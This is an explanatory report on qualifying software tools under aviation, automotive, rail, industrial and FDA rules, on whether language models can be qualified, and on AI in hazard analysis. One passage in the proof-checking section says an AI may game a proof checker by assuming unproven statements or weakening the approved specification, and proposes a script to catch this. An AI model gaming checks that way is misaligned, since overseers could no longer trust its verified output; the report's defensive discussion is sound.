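People in the industry sometimes disagree about where this boundary lies. Tests of Level A software must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) concludes that any tool used to measure this coverage must reach TQL-4. LDRA, which sells such tools, places its own under criterion 3 and therefore at TQL-5. LDRA's reading fits Pothon's explanation better, as long as the engineers use the measurement only to show coverage. The disagreement is a good reason for a company to settle the level with the authority before it buys the tool.

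Finally, the company considers a drafting aid that writes test procedures from a list of test cases. Engineers review every procedure as thoroughly as they would a colleague's, so the tool needs no qualification. If they reviewed only a sample, nobody would have verified the rest, and the tool would need TQL-5 under criterion 3. If the aid instead wrote source code that the engineers didn't verify, it would need TQL-1.

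A company can also use one tool to check another. If a qualified checker verifies the output of an unqualified generator, the generator may not need qualification. According to Pothon, the company must then consider whether the checker covers every objective that applies to the output and whether its configuration is correct. The two tools must not interfere with each other, and a single error must not be able to affect both. Two tools from different vendors could fail this last condition if both use the same library to read the source code.

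These rules concern tools for writing and checking software. DO-178C starts from the requirements given to the software team and leaves the engineers responsible for the whole system to establish whether those requirements are right. The table of criteria therefore gives no level for a program that helps to draft a hazard analysis.

### Road vehicles

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics and software in road vehicles. It grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Part 8 covers tools, and Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* explains how it classifies them.

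Engineers first determine the tool impact. They choose TI1 if they can argue that the tool could not possibly introduce an error or fail to detect one, and TI2 in all other cases. They then estimate how likely it is that something will prevent or detect a malfunction of the tool. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers everything else. The two ratings together give the tool confidence level (TCL):

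| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

At TCL1 the tool needs no qualification. At TCL2 and TCL3 the engineers choose from four methods: citing the tool's record in earlier use, evaluating its development process, validating the tool itself (mainly by testing), or using a tool developed to a safety standard. How strongly ISO 26262 recommends each method depends on the TCL and the ASIL.

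Siemens validates its own tools because people may not have followed a process even if it was audited. This is a fair objection to relying on audits, although Siemens has an interest in making it because it sells tools that it has qualified through validation.

Vendors sometimes advertise that a tool has "achieved" TCL2. This makes little sense, because the level describes a particular use of the tool, and a higher number only means more work for the engineers. Siemens also warns against reports that claim to cover all future versions of a tool. It warns against certificates for a fixed sequence of tools too, because even a slight difference in the customer's sequence can invalidate the certificate.

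*ISO 26262 - Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs* (Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues) shows how a tool's level depends on the checks around it. In its example, a compiler turns source code into a program that runs on a chip in the car, and a testing tool runs the program and compares its outputs with the expected values. If a defect in the compiler corrupts the program, this comparison will very probably reveal it. Judged on that error alone, the compiler is rated TI2 and TD1, which puts it at TCL1, so it needs no qualification.

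But the same compiler also builds the extra code that runs the tests. A defect there could make a faulty program appear to pass, and nothing in the original sequence would catch it. Under the standard's definitions, this is TD3 and therefore TCL3. A tool takes the worst level among its uses, so the whole compiler would need qualification. The engineers could instead repeat the tests at least once before release with a different compiler and a different coverage tool. If they had high confidence that this would expose the defect, the first compiler would return to TCL1 without being changed. Slotosch and colleagues warn that the second compiler helps less if both contain the same commercial component for reading source code.

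They applied this analysis to a real set of 37 tools with 136 distinct uses in automotive software development. With the checks the engineers already carried out, 11 tools needed qualification. After the company added further checks and restrictions, only one did. Many of the additions took little effort. For example, the engineers could log every command sent to the compiler, and somebody would then read the log to make sure the settings were right.

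The analysis took an average of two days per tool. Slotosch and colleagues guess that qualifying a tool takes ten days. At that rate, analysing all 37 tools and qualifying the one that still needed it would take 84 days. A quick classification from earlier literature could place only 25 of the tools, which would have left 12 to qualify, or 120 days of work. The saving would be considerable even if qualification took somewhat less than ten days. Most of the authors worked for Validas, which developed the modelling software they used.

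In aviation, a tool does not need qualification if its output is fully verified, but partial verification earns no credit. ISO 26262 gives some credit for partial verification too. Slotosch and colleagues write that aviation's classification, unlike that of ISO 26262, does not depend on whether another step would catch the tool's errors. This is true of the five tool qualification levels (TQLs), but not of the earlier decision about whether the tool needs qualification at all.

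The automotive approach is closer to how errors get through, because even an imperfect check reduces the danger. But it relies more on opinion. Siemens calls the detection rating subjective and doubts that a vendor can easily justify TD1. A company that wants to avoid qualifying a tool can add a check, declare high confidence in it and move the tool to TCL1. A reviewer may find it hard to prove that the confidence is misplaced.

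### Industrial plants and railways

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant. It divides the tools that engineers use during development into three classes. European railways use the same classes, and CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the standard known as EN 50716, defines them for signalling and for software on trains:

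- T1 tools produce nothing that can contribute, directly or indirectly, to the program or its data. One example is a text editor.
- T2 tools help to test or verify the design or the program. They can fail to reveal a defect but cannot create one. Examples include a static analyser, which examines code without running it, and a tool that measures test coverage.
- T3 tools produce something that can contribute to the program or its data, as a compiler does.

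The engineers' obligations then depend on the safety integrity level (SIL) of the software, which runs from 1 to 4, with a "basic integrity" category below it. For SIL 1 to 4, a T1 tool only has to be suitable for the job. For a T2 tool, the engineers must also identify how its output could be wrong and how they will avoid or handle this. The tool needs a clear specification or manual, and the engineers may use only versions they have justified. A T3 tool needs all of this, plus evidence that its output is correct or that something will detect the failures.

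EN 50716 gives the engineers several ways to provide this evidence. They can rely on a documented history of successful use, validate the tool, or use a second, different tool. Suppose a program calculates where to place balises, the transponders between the rails that tell a passing train where it is. Its output becomes data in the signalling system, so it is a T3 tool. The engineers could run a second program that does the same calculation and compare the results, or one that works backwards from the positions to the original input. They could also use an independent program that checks the positions against the rules for placing balises. This last option is often the easiest, because checking a layout against rules can be much simpler than producing one.

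The standard also lets engineers verify the output of a T3 tool themselves. It gives the example of an untrusted compiler, which engineers may use if they test and analyse the compiled program thoroughly enough to find the kinds of error a faulty compiler might cause, and repeat the tests and analysis every time they recompile the program.

When evidence about a tool itself is unavailable, IEC 61508 also accepts measures that control the effects of the tool's faults, and the railway standard is clearer on this point. Slotosch and colleagues therefore go too far when they criticise IEC 61508 for classifying each tool in isolation and leaving no way to avoid qualifying T3 tools. Adding a check never turns a T3 tool into a T2 tool, but the check can supply much of the evidence that the T3 tool needs.

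Engineers must also justify each new version of a T2 or T3 tool that they use. They can reuse the evidence for the old version if they can show that the new one is compatible with the other tools and is unlikely to contain significant new faults. To show this, they need a credible list of what the supplier changed, which may be hard to get from a supplier that updates its product every few weeks.

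The tool classes are least convincing for the early stages of a project. EN 50716 gives a requirements tool that does not generate code as an example of T1, so such a tool needs almost no justification. This is reasonable for a program that stores and numbers requirements, but less reasonable for one that writes them, because engineers will turn a wrong requirement into wrong code. A program that writes requirements arguably contributes to the code "indirectly", which would make it a T3 tool, but the standard's example suggests T1. A draft amendment described in EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026) would add guidance on AI in support tools without changing the technical requirements.

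### Making medical devices

In the United States, medical device manufacturers must validate the software they use in production and quality management. *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), the current guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how to do this. It replaced a version from September 2025. The guidance is not binding, although the duty to validate is. It covers the software that runs the factory and its records, including AI tools, but not the software inside the device.

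The manufacturer considers how each function of the software could foreseeably fail, even if the failure is unlikely. A function has a high process risk if its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. This includes software that controls a temperature essential to the safety of the device, or that decides, with little or no human review, whether a product is acceptable. Software that only records data for somebody to review is generally not high-risk.

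The checks a program needs can depend on how it is used. If staff type the times and temperatures of a curing process into an ordinary spreadsheet, the manufacturer may need to do little more than assess the supplier and install the program properly. If they add a formula that calculates whether the process is performing well, the manufacturer may have to validate the formula.

Two examples in the guidance show how one human check can lower a program's risk rating. In the first, a program orders materials and has them delivered to the production line, and a qualified person checks them before use. The program might deliver the wrong material, but this person should reject it, so the manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate. In the second, the program also checks the materials. A mistake could then go straight into the product, so the manufacturer rates the risk as high.

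For a high-risk function, the FDA suggests more rigorous testing, such as written test cases with expected results. For other functions, testers may explore the program freely or try inputs they suspect will break it. In either case, the manufacturer records the intended use, the risk analysis, the tests, any problems and the conclusion. In a sample record, a tester types text into a spreadsheet field meant for numbers and gets an error. The manufacturer restricts the field to numbers, tests it again and accepts the spreadsheet.

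The FDA's approach is much less demanding than DO-330. That is appropriate for most factory software, because a bad delivery of screws is easier to catch than a wrong instruction in a flight computer. But the qualified person in the FDA's first example does the same job as the engineer who reviews a tool's output in aviation, and the manufacturer needs less evidence about the software when someone checks its output.

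### How the rules compare

| Rules | What determines the class | Effect of checks outside the tool | Strictest demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: DO-178C and DO-330 | The software level, and whether the tool can insert an error, miss one or justify dropping other work | Full verification of the output removes the need for qualification; partial verification does not | TQL-1, comparable to developing the airborne software |
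| Road vehicles: ISO 26262 | Whether the tool can cause or miss an error, and how likely something is to catch it | Better checks lower the level by degrees, down to no qualification | Qualification by a method suited to the TCL and the ASIL |
| Industry: IEC 61508 | Whether the tool can contribute to the program or only to its verification | The class stays the same, but controls can make up for missing evidence about the tool | Evidence that a T3 tool meets its specification |
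| Railways: EN 50716 | The same | The class stays the same, but checks of the output count as evidence | Evidence that a T3 tool's output is right or that something detects its failures |
| Medical-device production: FDA guidance | Whether a failure could foreseeably compromise safety | A human check can take a function out of the high-risk group | Testing in proportion to the danger to patients |

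All these rules give credit for human checking on the assumption that it works. Before a company can rely on a TQL-1 code generator, the generator's developer has to test every function and examine how it fails. If engineers review the generator's output instead, the company has to show that they were qualified, followed a procedure and recorded the result, but it does not have to plant errors in the output and count how many they find.

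If a drafting aid writes 1,000 test procedures and 20 of them are wrong, reviewers who catch 95% of the mistakes will leave one faulty procedure in the project, while reviewers who catch 60% will leave eight. Under DO-178C the aid needs no qualification in either case, because engineers reviewed everything. Similarly, the compiler stays at TCL1 even if the person who reads its log file is careful on the first day and barely looks by the hundredth.

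Aviation's record offers some support for the rules, since Bloomfield and Rushby trace no accident of a modern aircraft to a failure of verification. But people wrote most of the material behind that record, and the colleagues who reviewed it had some idea of the mistakes to expect. Automation bias, which experiments on AI-written drafts have examined, may make reviewers less careful with a tool's drafts, and the rules would still give the company full credit for the review.

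## Can a language model be qualified as a tool?

Companies that want to stop reviewing a language model's output would have to qualify the model. In *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, a presentation for the German company Astra Labs, Seres (2025) describes qualification under DO-330 as "currently not feasible for LLMs". This is probably right for the uses that would save the most work, such as writing flight-control code that nobody reviews.

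A strong objection to qualifying a language model as a tool is that engineers cannot say in advance which inputs it will get wrong. The more usual objection, that its output is partly random, is weaker. Charrier (2026), in *AI-Based Tooling*, told a workshop on safety-critical Linux that AI results are always probabilistic and so do not really fit a process built on determinism. However, engineers can make a model give the same output for the same input, and they can stop its version from changing.

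### Making the output repeatable

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero the program always picks the most probable token, so the same request should always get the same answer, but on many commercial services it does not always do so.

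*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why, drawing on Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits calculates (1000 + 4) + 4 as 1000, because it rounds 1004 down each time, but 1000 + (4 + 4) as 1010, because it rounds 1008 up.

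A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which its chips add numbers, which can change how the sums are rounded. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token. An engineer's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the time.

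Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the batch no longer affects the order of addition. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B then produced identical output in 1,000 repeated runs, but with a slowdown of about 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for a later version. A company could also run a model on its own computers and process one request at a time, which keeps the batch constant but wastes much of the hardware's capacity.

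As Kornecki pointed out, a deterministic tool only has to give the same output for the same input, and a model set up to do this meets that definition. Engineers can then reproduce an error and investigate it, but the model is no more accurate. If it misreads a requirement, it will misread it the same way every time it gets the same input, and a slight rewording of the request may still change the answer unpredictably.

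### Fixing the version

According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a company can reuse a DO-330 qualification without further work only if the tool's version, the environment it runs in, the requirements it has to meet, its qualification level and the supporting records all stay the same. If the tool itself changes, the company has to analyse which parts of the old qualification still hold and renew the rest.

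Cloud services make it difficult to keep a qualified model unchanged. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may put a new version of a model behind the same name without announcing it, although OpenAI supplies a "fingerprint" with its answers to help customers notice changes. A company can avoid the problem by downloading a model whose developer publishes the weights (the numbers set during training) and storing a copy with the software that runs it, the settings and the standing instructions. But this rules out models that developers offer only through their own servers, and the company must either keep using an ageing model or repeat the qualification for a newer one.

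CENELEC gives similar advice in the draft amendment to its railway standard, which it circulated for comment in April 2026. For tools that rely on changing models or outside services, it suggests keeping local copies and recording the versions of the models and data. Railway signalling can stay in service for decades, and records can disappear in that time. The ELISA Project, which works on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, mentions in a workshop recap that code collections had vanished from the internet and that, years later, nobody could verify what had compiled a safety-qualified program.

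Ordinary tools have this problem too. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches code for errors, warns that each release that changes the program's capabilities may need a new qualification. Keeping a language model at a fixed version therefore takes money and discipline, as it does for any other tool.

### Requirements, tests and failure modes

The other obstacles come from how developers make language models, and no setting removes them.

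Qualification starts with written requirements for the tool. For a compiler, the definition of the programming language largely determines what counts as correct output. No such definition exists for "list every hazard in this design". Narrower tasks are easier to specify. For example, a company could require a model to report whether each line of a requirements document states a value, a unit and a tolerance, and people would agree on nearly all the right answers.

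Testing is the next difficulty. Engineers can test an ordinary program on a small sample of inputs because many inputs take the same path through the code. They also measure how much of the code their tests have run, to find paths they have missed. This measurement is almost useless for a language model, because the program that runs the model is fairly short and nearly every request uses most of it, whether the answer is right or wrong. Requests differ in how their input interacts with the model's billions of weights, and nobody knows how to divide those interactions into groups that one test each could represent. CENELEC's draft makes much the same point about machine-learned software inside railway systems.

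Testers could instead estimate the error rate from a large random sample of cases, as they would for an AI assessor, but the estimate holds only for cases like those in the sample. A model tested on a company's previous ten autopilots might make more errors on an eleventh that uses a new type of sensor.

Engineers also need to know how a tool fails. When a compiler has a known bug, its vendor can often describe the kind of code that triggers it, and engineers avoid writing such code. People know many kinds of language-model error but seldom know what triggers them. Seres gives the example of an engineer who asks a model to test a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The model writes a test that runs the function on a reading of 1,000 and compares the result with an expected value, but the test gets that expected value by calling the same function, so it passes however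 wrong the temperature is. A careful reviewer would probably notice the mistake, but qualification is meant to make that review unnecessary.

How much these obstacles matter depends on the qualification level. A frozen model with repeatable outputs and one narrow checking task could conceivably qualify at TQL-5, which requires no documents from the tool's developer, if the authority accepted statistical evidence. At TQL-1, nobody could currently supply the required account of every function and failure of a general-purpose language model, though research into how models reach their answers might eventually change this. For now, Seres's verdict seems right for the strictest levels but slightly too broad for the lowest.

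### What the standards bodies are writing

The main international document on this subject is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. The report provides information but does not impose requirements. It covers the use of AI to design and develop safety systems, as well as AI inside them.

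The report classifies each use of AI in two ways. One is the usage level, which describes where the AI is used. Levels A1 and A2 are for AI inside the safety system. Levels B1 and B2 are for AI that engineers use only during development. B1 applies if the function they develop can make decisions automatically, and B2 applies if it cannot. A language model that writes code for an automatic emergency shutdown would be at B1. Level C is for AI outside the safety function that can affect it indirectly, and level D is for AI that engineers have separated well enough to have no effect on the safety function.

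The technology class describes how well existing methods can deal with the AI:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up the difference.
- **Class III:** nobody knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.

One AI system can contain parts from different classes. The software libraries that carry out a neural network's arithmetic can be in class I because engineers can review them like any other code, but the trained model is more likely to be in class II or III. This split is also why code coverage is so uninformative.

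Qualifying a language model at B1 therefore depends almost entirely on whether it belongs in class II or class III. For class II, the company would need an "appropriate set of requirements", which it would work out from existing standards and the report's later chapters. For class III, the report offers no route to qualification. It gives no ruling on language models, and its table has the same entry for B1 and B2, so it is of limited help to an engineer with a particular tool in mind.

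The successor to TR 5469 will be ISO/IEC TS 22440, a three-part technical specification being written by a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts, according to BSI, the British standards body. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, describes Part 1 as containing requirements, and DIN lists Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 will give examples. The scope now includes using AI to verify safety functions as well as to design and develop them. The ELISA Project's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) points to the draft's Appendix C, which covers classifying and qualifying AI tools and could fill the gap that TR 5469 leaves.

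ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* is still a draft. Voting on the committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. Committees can change a text considerably after this stage, so a company that designed its process around the appendix now would be taking a risk.

### What authorities and industry accept now

EASA (2026) applied the logic of DO-178C to AI tools in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. Full, independent verification of a tool's output can still make qualification unnecessary. If nobody verifies output that safety work depends on, EASA wants qualification to be as strict as the risk warrants. The paper gives no method for qualifying a language model.

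More detailed rules may follow. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "trustworthy AI tools" as a separate strand of the agency's work for 2024 to 2027. EASA's first proposed AI rules, from November 2025, mainly concern systems that assist or cooperate with people. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had yet to respond to the public comments on them. Industry committees had planned to publish their own aviation standard on AI, ED-324/ARP6983, by the end of 2026.

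An interim FAA policy bars the agency's staff from citing generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision, according to AIN (2025). The policy does not cover the tools that applicants use.

Participants at the ELISA workshop in London in June 2026 worked on the assumption that engineers should use AI, keep a person in the loop and claim no certification credit for its output until the standards cover its use. They also agreed to revive a working group on tools, which will first classify the findings of programs that check code and work out where AI can responsibly help.

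In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) showed the workshop a more ambitious plan from the chip company Nvidia, in which a language model reviews software requirements for vehicles and flags possible errors but cannot edit them. Nvidia tunes the model to favour false alarms over missed errors. Di Miscio and Saracino rate the tool TI2 under ISO 26262, because it could mask an error, and TD1, because they have high confidence that other steps would prevent or detect its mistakes. Together these ratings give TCL1, which requires no qualification. They add that the tool should not be used as the only evidence that the requirements are adequate.

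Letting AI criticise before it is allowed to write is a sensible order. The TD1 rating is harder to accept. Di Miscio and Saracino justify automation by pointing to tens of millions of pairs of documents that might conflict, which would take people tens of thousands of working days to compare. If people cannot compare all those pairs, they also cannot find the conflicts that the model missed. The high confidence must then come mostly from later testing, which is poor at exposing wrong requirements. (Others have proposed qualifying the whole workflow, reviewers included, instead of the tool.)

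### Trusting a checker instead

The most promising alternative to qualifying the AI is to have a smaller, better-understood program check its output. This works when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, a simple program can compare the positions of the railway balises with the rules.

Some checks of this kind catch only some errors. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (Lalchandani, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that uses Boeing's AI to write requirements and tests for avionics. To evaluate the tests, the framework inserts a single deliberate fault into a sample model and checks whether they detect it. This would expose the useless temperature test, which would pass however badly the function was broken, but not a test that has the wrong expected temperature because it was copied from a wrong requirement.

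Other programs examine the code itself. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) used ESBMC to check C code against safety properties its engineers had defined. ESBMC considers all possible inputs, but it normally follows the program for only a limited number of steps. *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* proposes checking AI-written material with static analysis and code coverage so that people rarely need to intervene, though its concept is mostly theoretical. Those two checks can find forbidden constructions and untested code, but they cannot establish that the code does what it should.

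A machine-checked proof can establish that, relative to a written specification. The process has five steps:

1. Engineers write the specification in a formal language, which gives each statement one exact mathematical meaning, and a responsible person approves it.
2. The AI writes the program, along with a proof that the program meets the specification for every permitted input.
3. A proof checker examines each step of the proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic.
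4. If the checker rejects the proof, the AI tries again. It can fail a thousand times without harming anything but the computing budget.
5. Once the checker accepts the proof, engineers compile the program and test it on the real equipment.

A proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found, so the AI that produces it can be random, unexplained and change every week. Engineers have to trust the program that checks the proof, which can be small. The logical core of HOL Light, a proof checker Intel has used to verify arithmetic in its chips, is about 400 lines long. An expert can read all of it, and other people can write a second checker and compare the results.

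Proof languages usually have a command for assuming a statement without proving it. The command is useful in unfinished work, but an AI system may use it to get a proof accepted. The AI might also weaken the specification. A simple script should therefore reject any unapproved assumption and confirm that the specification still matches, character for character, the one the person approved. The engineers also rely on the compiler, the hardware and the formal definition of the programming language being correct.

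### Proofs in aircraft certification

Aviation already has rules for using proofs. EASA recognises DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, which lets an applicant replace some reviews and tests with mathematical analysis. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it might not. The applicant must justify every assumption in the analysis. Airbus had replaced some tests of individual software units with proofs on the A380 before DO-333 was published.

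DO-333 still requires some testing on the actual flight computer, because a proof about source code cannot detect a faulty connection or a processor that responds too slowly. An applicant who proves properties of the source code must also show that those properties still hold in the compiled code.

These conditions concern the notation, the method and the assumptions, so an AI-written proof could in principle earn the same credit as an engineer's. The checker would need qualification if nobody verified its results by other means. For the most critical software, the level would be TQL-4 or TQL-5, depending on what other work the applicant drops. *ESBMC* lists what qualifying its own program would require: a document stating what the tool should do and the limits of its coverage, a verification plan, a process for handling anomalies, and controls to ensure that engineers use the qualified version.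 A small proof checker can meet these requirements much more easily than a language model.

### How much AI can prove

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) measured how often off-the-shelf language models could complete the second step, writing a program and its proof from a formal specification. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. On an older and easier kind of Dafny task, in which the model only helps prove an existing program correct, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

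The three main figures come from different sets of problems, so they do not show exactly how much harder one language is than another. But there seems to be a trade-off. Dafny uses an automatic solver for much of the proof, which spares the model a lot of work but requires engineers to trust a large, complicated program. In Lean, the model has to supply more of the argument, and a small core checks it.

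Models have improved much since 2025, so these rates are probably too low for current ones. The larger uncertainty is whether the results extend to large systems. Most of the tasks were short, self-contained functions, whereas a flight computer's software has thousands of interacting parts, and somebody must first write a formal specification for them. Still, a sound checker makes even a 27% success rate more useful. If a model writes 100 functions and 27 are proved, the checker accepts those 27 and rejects the other 73, so engineers don't have to work out for themselves which ones are right.

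### A correct proof of the wrong requirement

Suppose a chemical reactor vessel becomes dangerous above 150 degrees, and a program must open a relief valve to prevent this. Let T be the true temperature and r the sensor reading. An engineer writes this specification: if r > 150, the valve is open.

The AI could satisfy the specification with a program that holds the valve open permanently, which would make the plant useless even though the proof was correct. The engineer therefore changes the specification to require that the valve be open when r > 150 and closed otherwise. The AI writes a one-line program, and the checker accepts the proof.

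This program is still unsafe. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 2 degrees, the vessel may be at 151 while the reading is 149, and the valve stays closed. The engineer lowers the threshold to 148 and adds the assumption that r is always within 2 degrees of T. The AI can now prove what the engineer wanted, which is that the valve is open whenever T > 150, because then r ≥ T − 2 > 148.

Then a wire breaks and the sensor reads zero. The assumption is now false, so the proof no longer guarantees anything, and the valve stays closed while the vessel overheats. The program has done what the specification required. The engineer could have added a second sensor, or required the valve to open whenever a reading is implausible, but only after thinking of the broken wire. No proof checker can report that a hazard is missing from the specification, because it has nothing to compare the specification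 with. The Boeing 737 MAX had this kind of flaw, and proving that the MCAS code met its requirements would not have prevented either crash.

The person who approves the specification therefore has a harder job than it may seem. A formal specification can be as long as the program and more difficult to read, so engineers will be tempted to let AI draft it as well. Charrier lists a version of this among the benefits of AI, where a model infers what existing code is meant to do and writes the requirements for it. That may help engineers understand old software. But if the code doesn't handle broken wires, requirements that a model derives from it probably won't cover them either, and the proof will still succeed.

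## How well does AI find hazards and judge safety arguments?

Engineers use hazard analysis to find dangers such as the broken sensor wire, ideally before anyone writes the specification that a program must satisfy. In experiments since 2023, language models have quickly produced long lists of possible hazards, many of which engineers found useful. The models are much worse at rating how serious a hazard is. Researchers still know little about how often the models miss a deadly hazard, because nobody has a complete list to compare their answers with.

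### The methods

Researchers have tried AI on several established methods, which examine a system in different ways. The chemical reactor vessel with a sensor, a control program and a relief valve can illustrate all of them.

In **failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA)**, engineers take each part in turn and list the ways it can fail and what would follow. One entry would be the broken sensor wire, which keeps the valve closed while the vessel overheats. Many companies then score each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.

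**A hazard and operability study (HAZOP)** starts from what the plant is meant to do. A team goes through the design and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each flow, pressure and temperature. "No flow" in the cooling line might lead the team to consider a failed pump, and "reverse flow" a missing check valve.

**A fault tree** works backwards from an accident. For example, a vessel bursts only if it overheats and its protection fails, and the protection fails if the sensor, the program or the valve fails. If these failures are independent, engineers multiply the probabilities of events that must happen together. Where any one event is enough, they add the probabilities as an approximation. If the vessel overheats once in ten years, and the sensor, program and valve each fail in one of every 300 overheatings, the protection fails in about one of every 100. The accident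 should therefore happen about once in 1,000 years.

**System-theoretic process analysis (STPA)** looks for accidents that can happen even when nothing breaks. It came from the observation that many accidents in complex systems begin with unsafe interactions between components that each work as designed (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, 2026). Engineers draw a diagram of what controls what. For every control action, they ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, perform it, perform it at the wrong time, stop it too soon or continue it too long. For example, opening the relief valve while a worker stands beside the vent would be an unsafe control action. The method suits cases like MCAS, which did what its designers had specified.

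Researchers have studied some of these methods more than others. In *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) sorted 90 papers published since 2023 on language models in safety engineering. They counted 29 on FMEA, 14 on safety cases and 10 each on fault trees and STPA. Across all methods, 26 of the papers discussed ideas without fully implementing them.

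### One line of a real worksheet

Carmakers that follow ISO 26262 use a related method called hazard analysis and risk assessment. For each hazardous event, engineers rate the exposure (how often the driving situation occurs, up to E4), the severity of the likely injuries (up to S3) and the controllability (how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid harm, up to C3). If no rating is zero, the sum of the three numbers determines the ASIL, the grade for the safety requirements. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Anything lower is "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough.

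*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a carmaking project and a language model's answer to it. A car travelling at 40 kilometres per hour is slowing down at an urban intersection when it produces unrequested drive force. A vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, is crossing 33 metres ahead.

| Rated by | Exposure | Severity | Controllability | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
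| Engineers | E4 | S3 | C1 | B |
| Language model | E4 | S3 | C3 | D |

The model and the engineers both rated the situation as common and a collision as potentially fatal, but their ratings differed on whether the driver could prevent it. At 40 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 11 metres in a second, so a driver who reacts within a second and then brakes hard would stop in about 20 metres, or under 30 if the car sped up a little first. The engineers' rating therefore looks right. The model's mistake would have made the carmaker do unnecessary work but would not have endangered anyone.

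### Suggesting hazards

The first experiments used a chat window and simple systems. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, asked ChatGPT about possible causes of hazards in three increasingly complex versions of a water heater. They concluded that such models might be useful to a human analyst. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, tried using ChatGPT for STPA. They divided risks into those that both the analyst and the model can identify, those that only one of them can identify, and those that neither can. A model helps most by identifying risks that the analyst would miss.

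Gangopadhyay and colleagues report that the same faults recurred in studies that relied only on prompt wording. Models missed rare hazards, repeated themselves, wrote generic entries, left assumptions unstated and proposed weak remedies.

Researchers have since given models more information. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, supplied a picture of the control diagram, the hazards already identified and some worked examples. They reported very strong results for unsafe control actions, for scenarios that could lead to a loss, and for links between items, with few wrong or useless outputs. Of 50 loss scenarios, 22 were linked to hazards outside the canonical set, and annotators judged all 22 correct and useful. Counting only matches with the canonical hazards might have made these 22 look like mistakes.

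Source documents help with FMEA too. *From Documents to Database* (2025) describes a test in which a small language model listed the places where 12 types of industrial equipment could fail, and compares its lists with experts' lists. When the model could read an entire guide to the equipment, 99% of the places it listed were right, and it found 84% of those on the experts' lists. Without any documents it did far worse. Even the better result would not justify skipping the experts' work, because leaving out a location also leaves out every failure that could happen there.

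Tetteh and colleagues tried to prevent omissions with a template. Their program creates four blank entries for every control action in the diagram, one for each type of unsafe control action. The model must either fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. With models from five companies, the program listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

The template prevents a model from stopping halfway through the analysis, but the model also draws the control diagram, and nothing ensures that the diagram is complete. If the model leaves out the maintenance technician who can disable the relief valve, the program creates no entries for the technician's actions. Tetteh and colleagues mainly measured consistency, behaviour on adversarial requests and coverage of a fixed set of principles, so their results do not show how many real hazards the models missed.

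Researchers have also tried using AI for HAZOP. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) applied multi-step prompts and worked examples to a portable water-production system, aiming to help a HAZOP team in the early stages. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) recommend better prompts, field-specific training and stronger reasoning to make such studies more reliable and practical.

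These experiments used different systems and scoring methods, so their results do not give a reliable rate of improvement. In 2023 the main worry was whether a model could identify a sensible hazard at all. A model with the right documents now usually can, and the main worry is what it has left out, which is harder to judge.

### Rating the risk

A poor hazard suggestion from a model wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time, but a wrong hazard rating can do more damage, as Boeing's rating of MCAS did.

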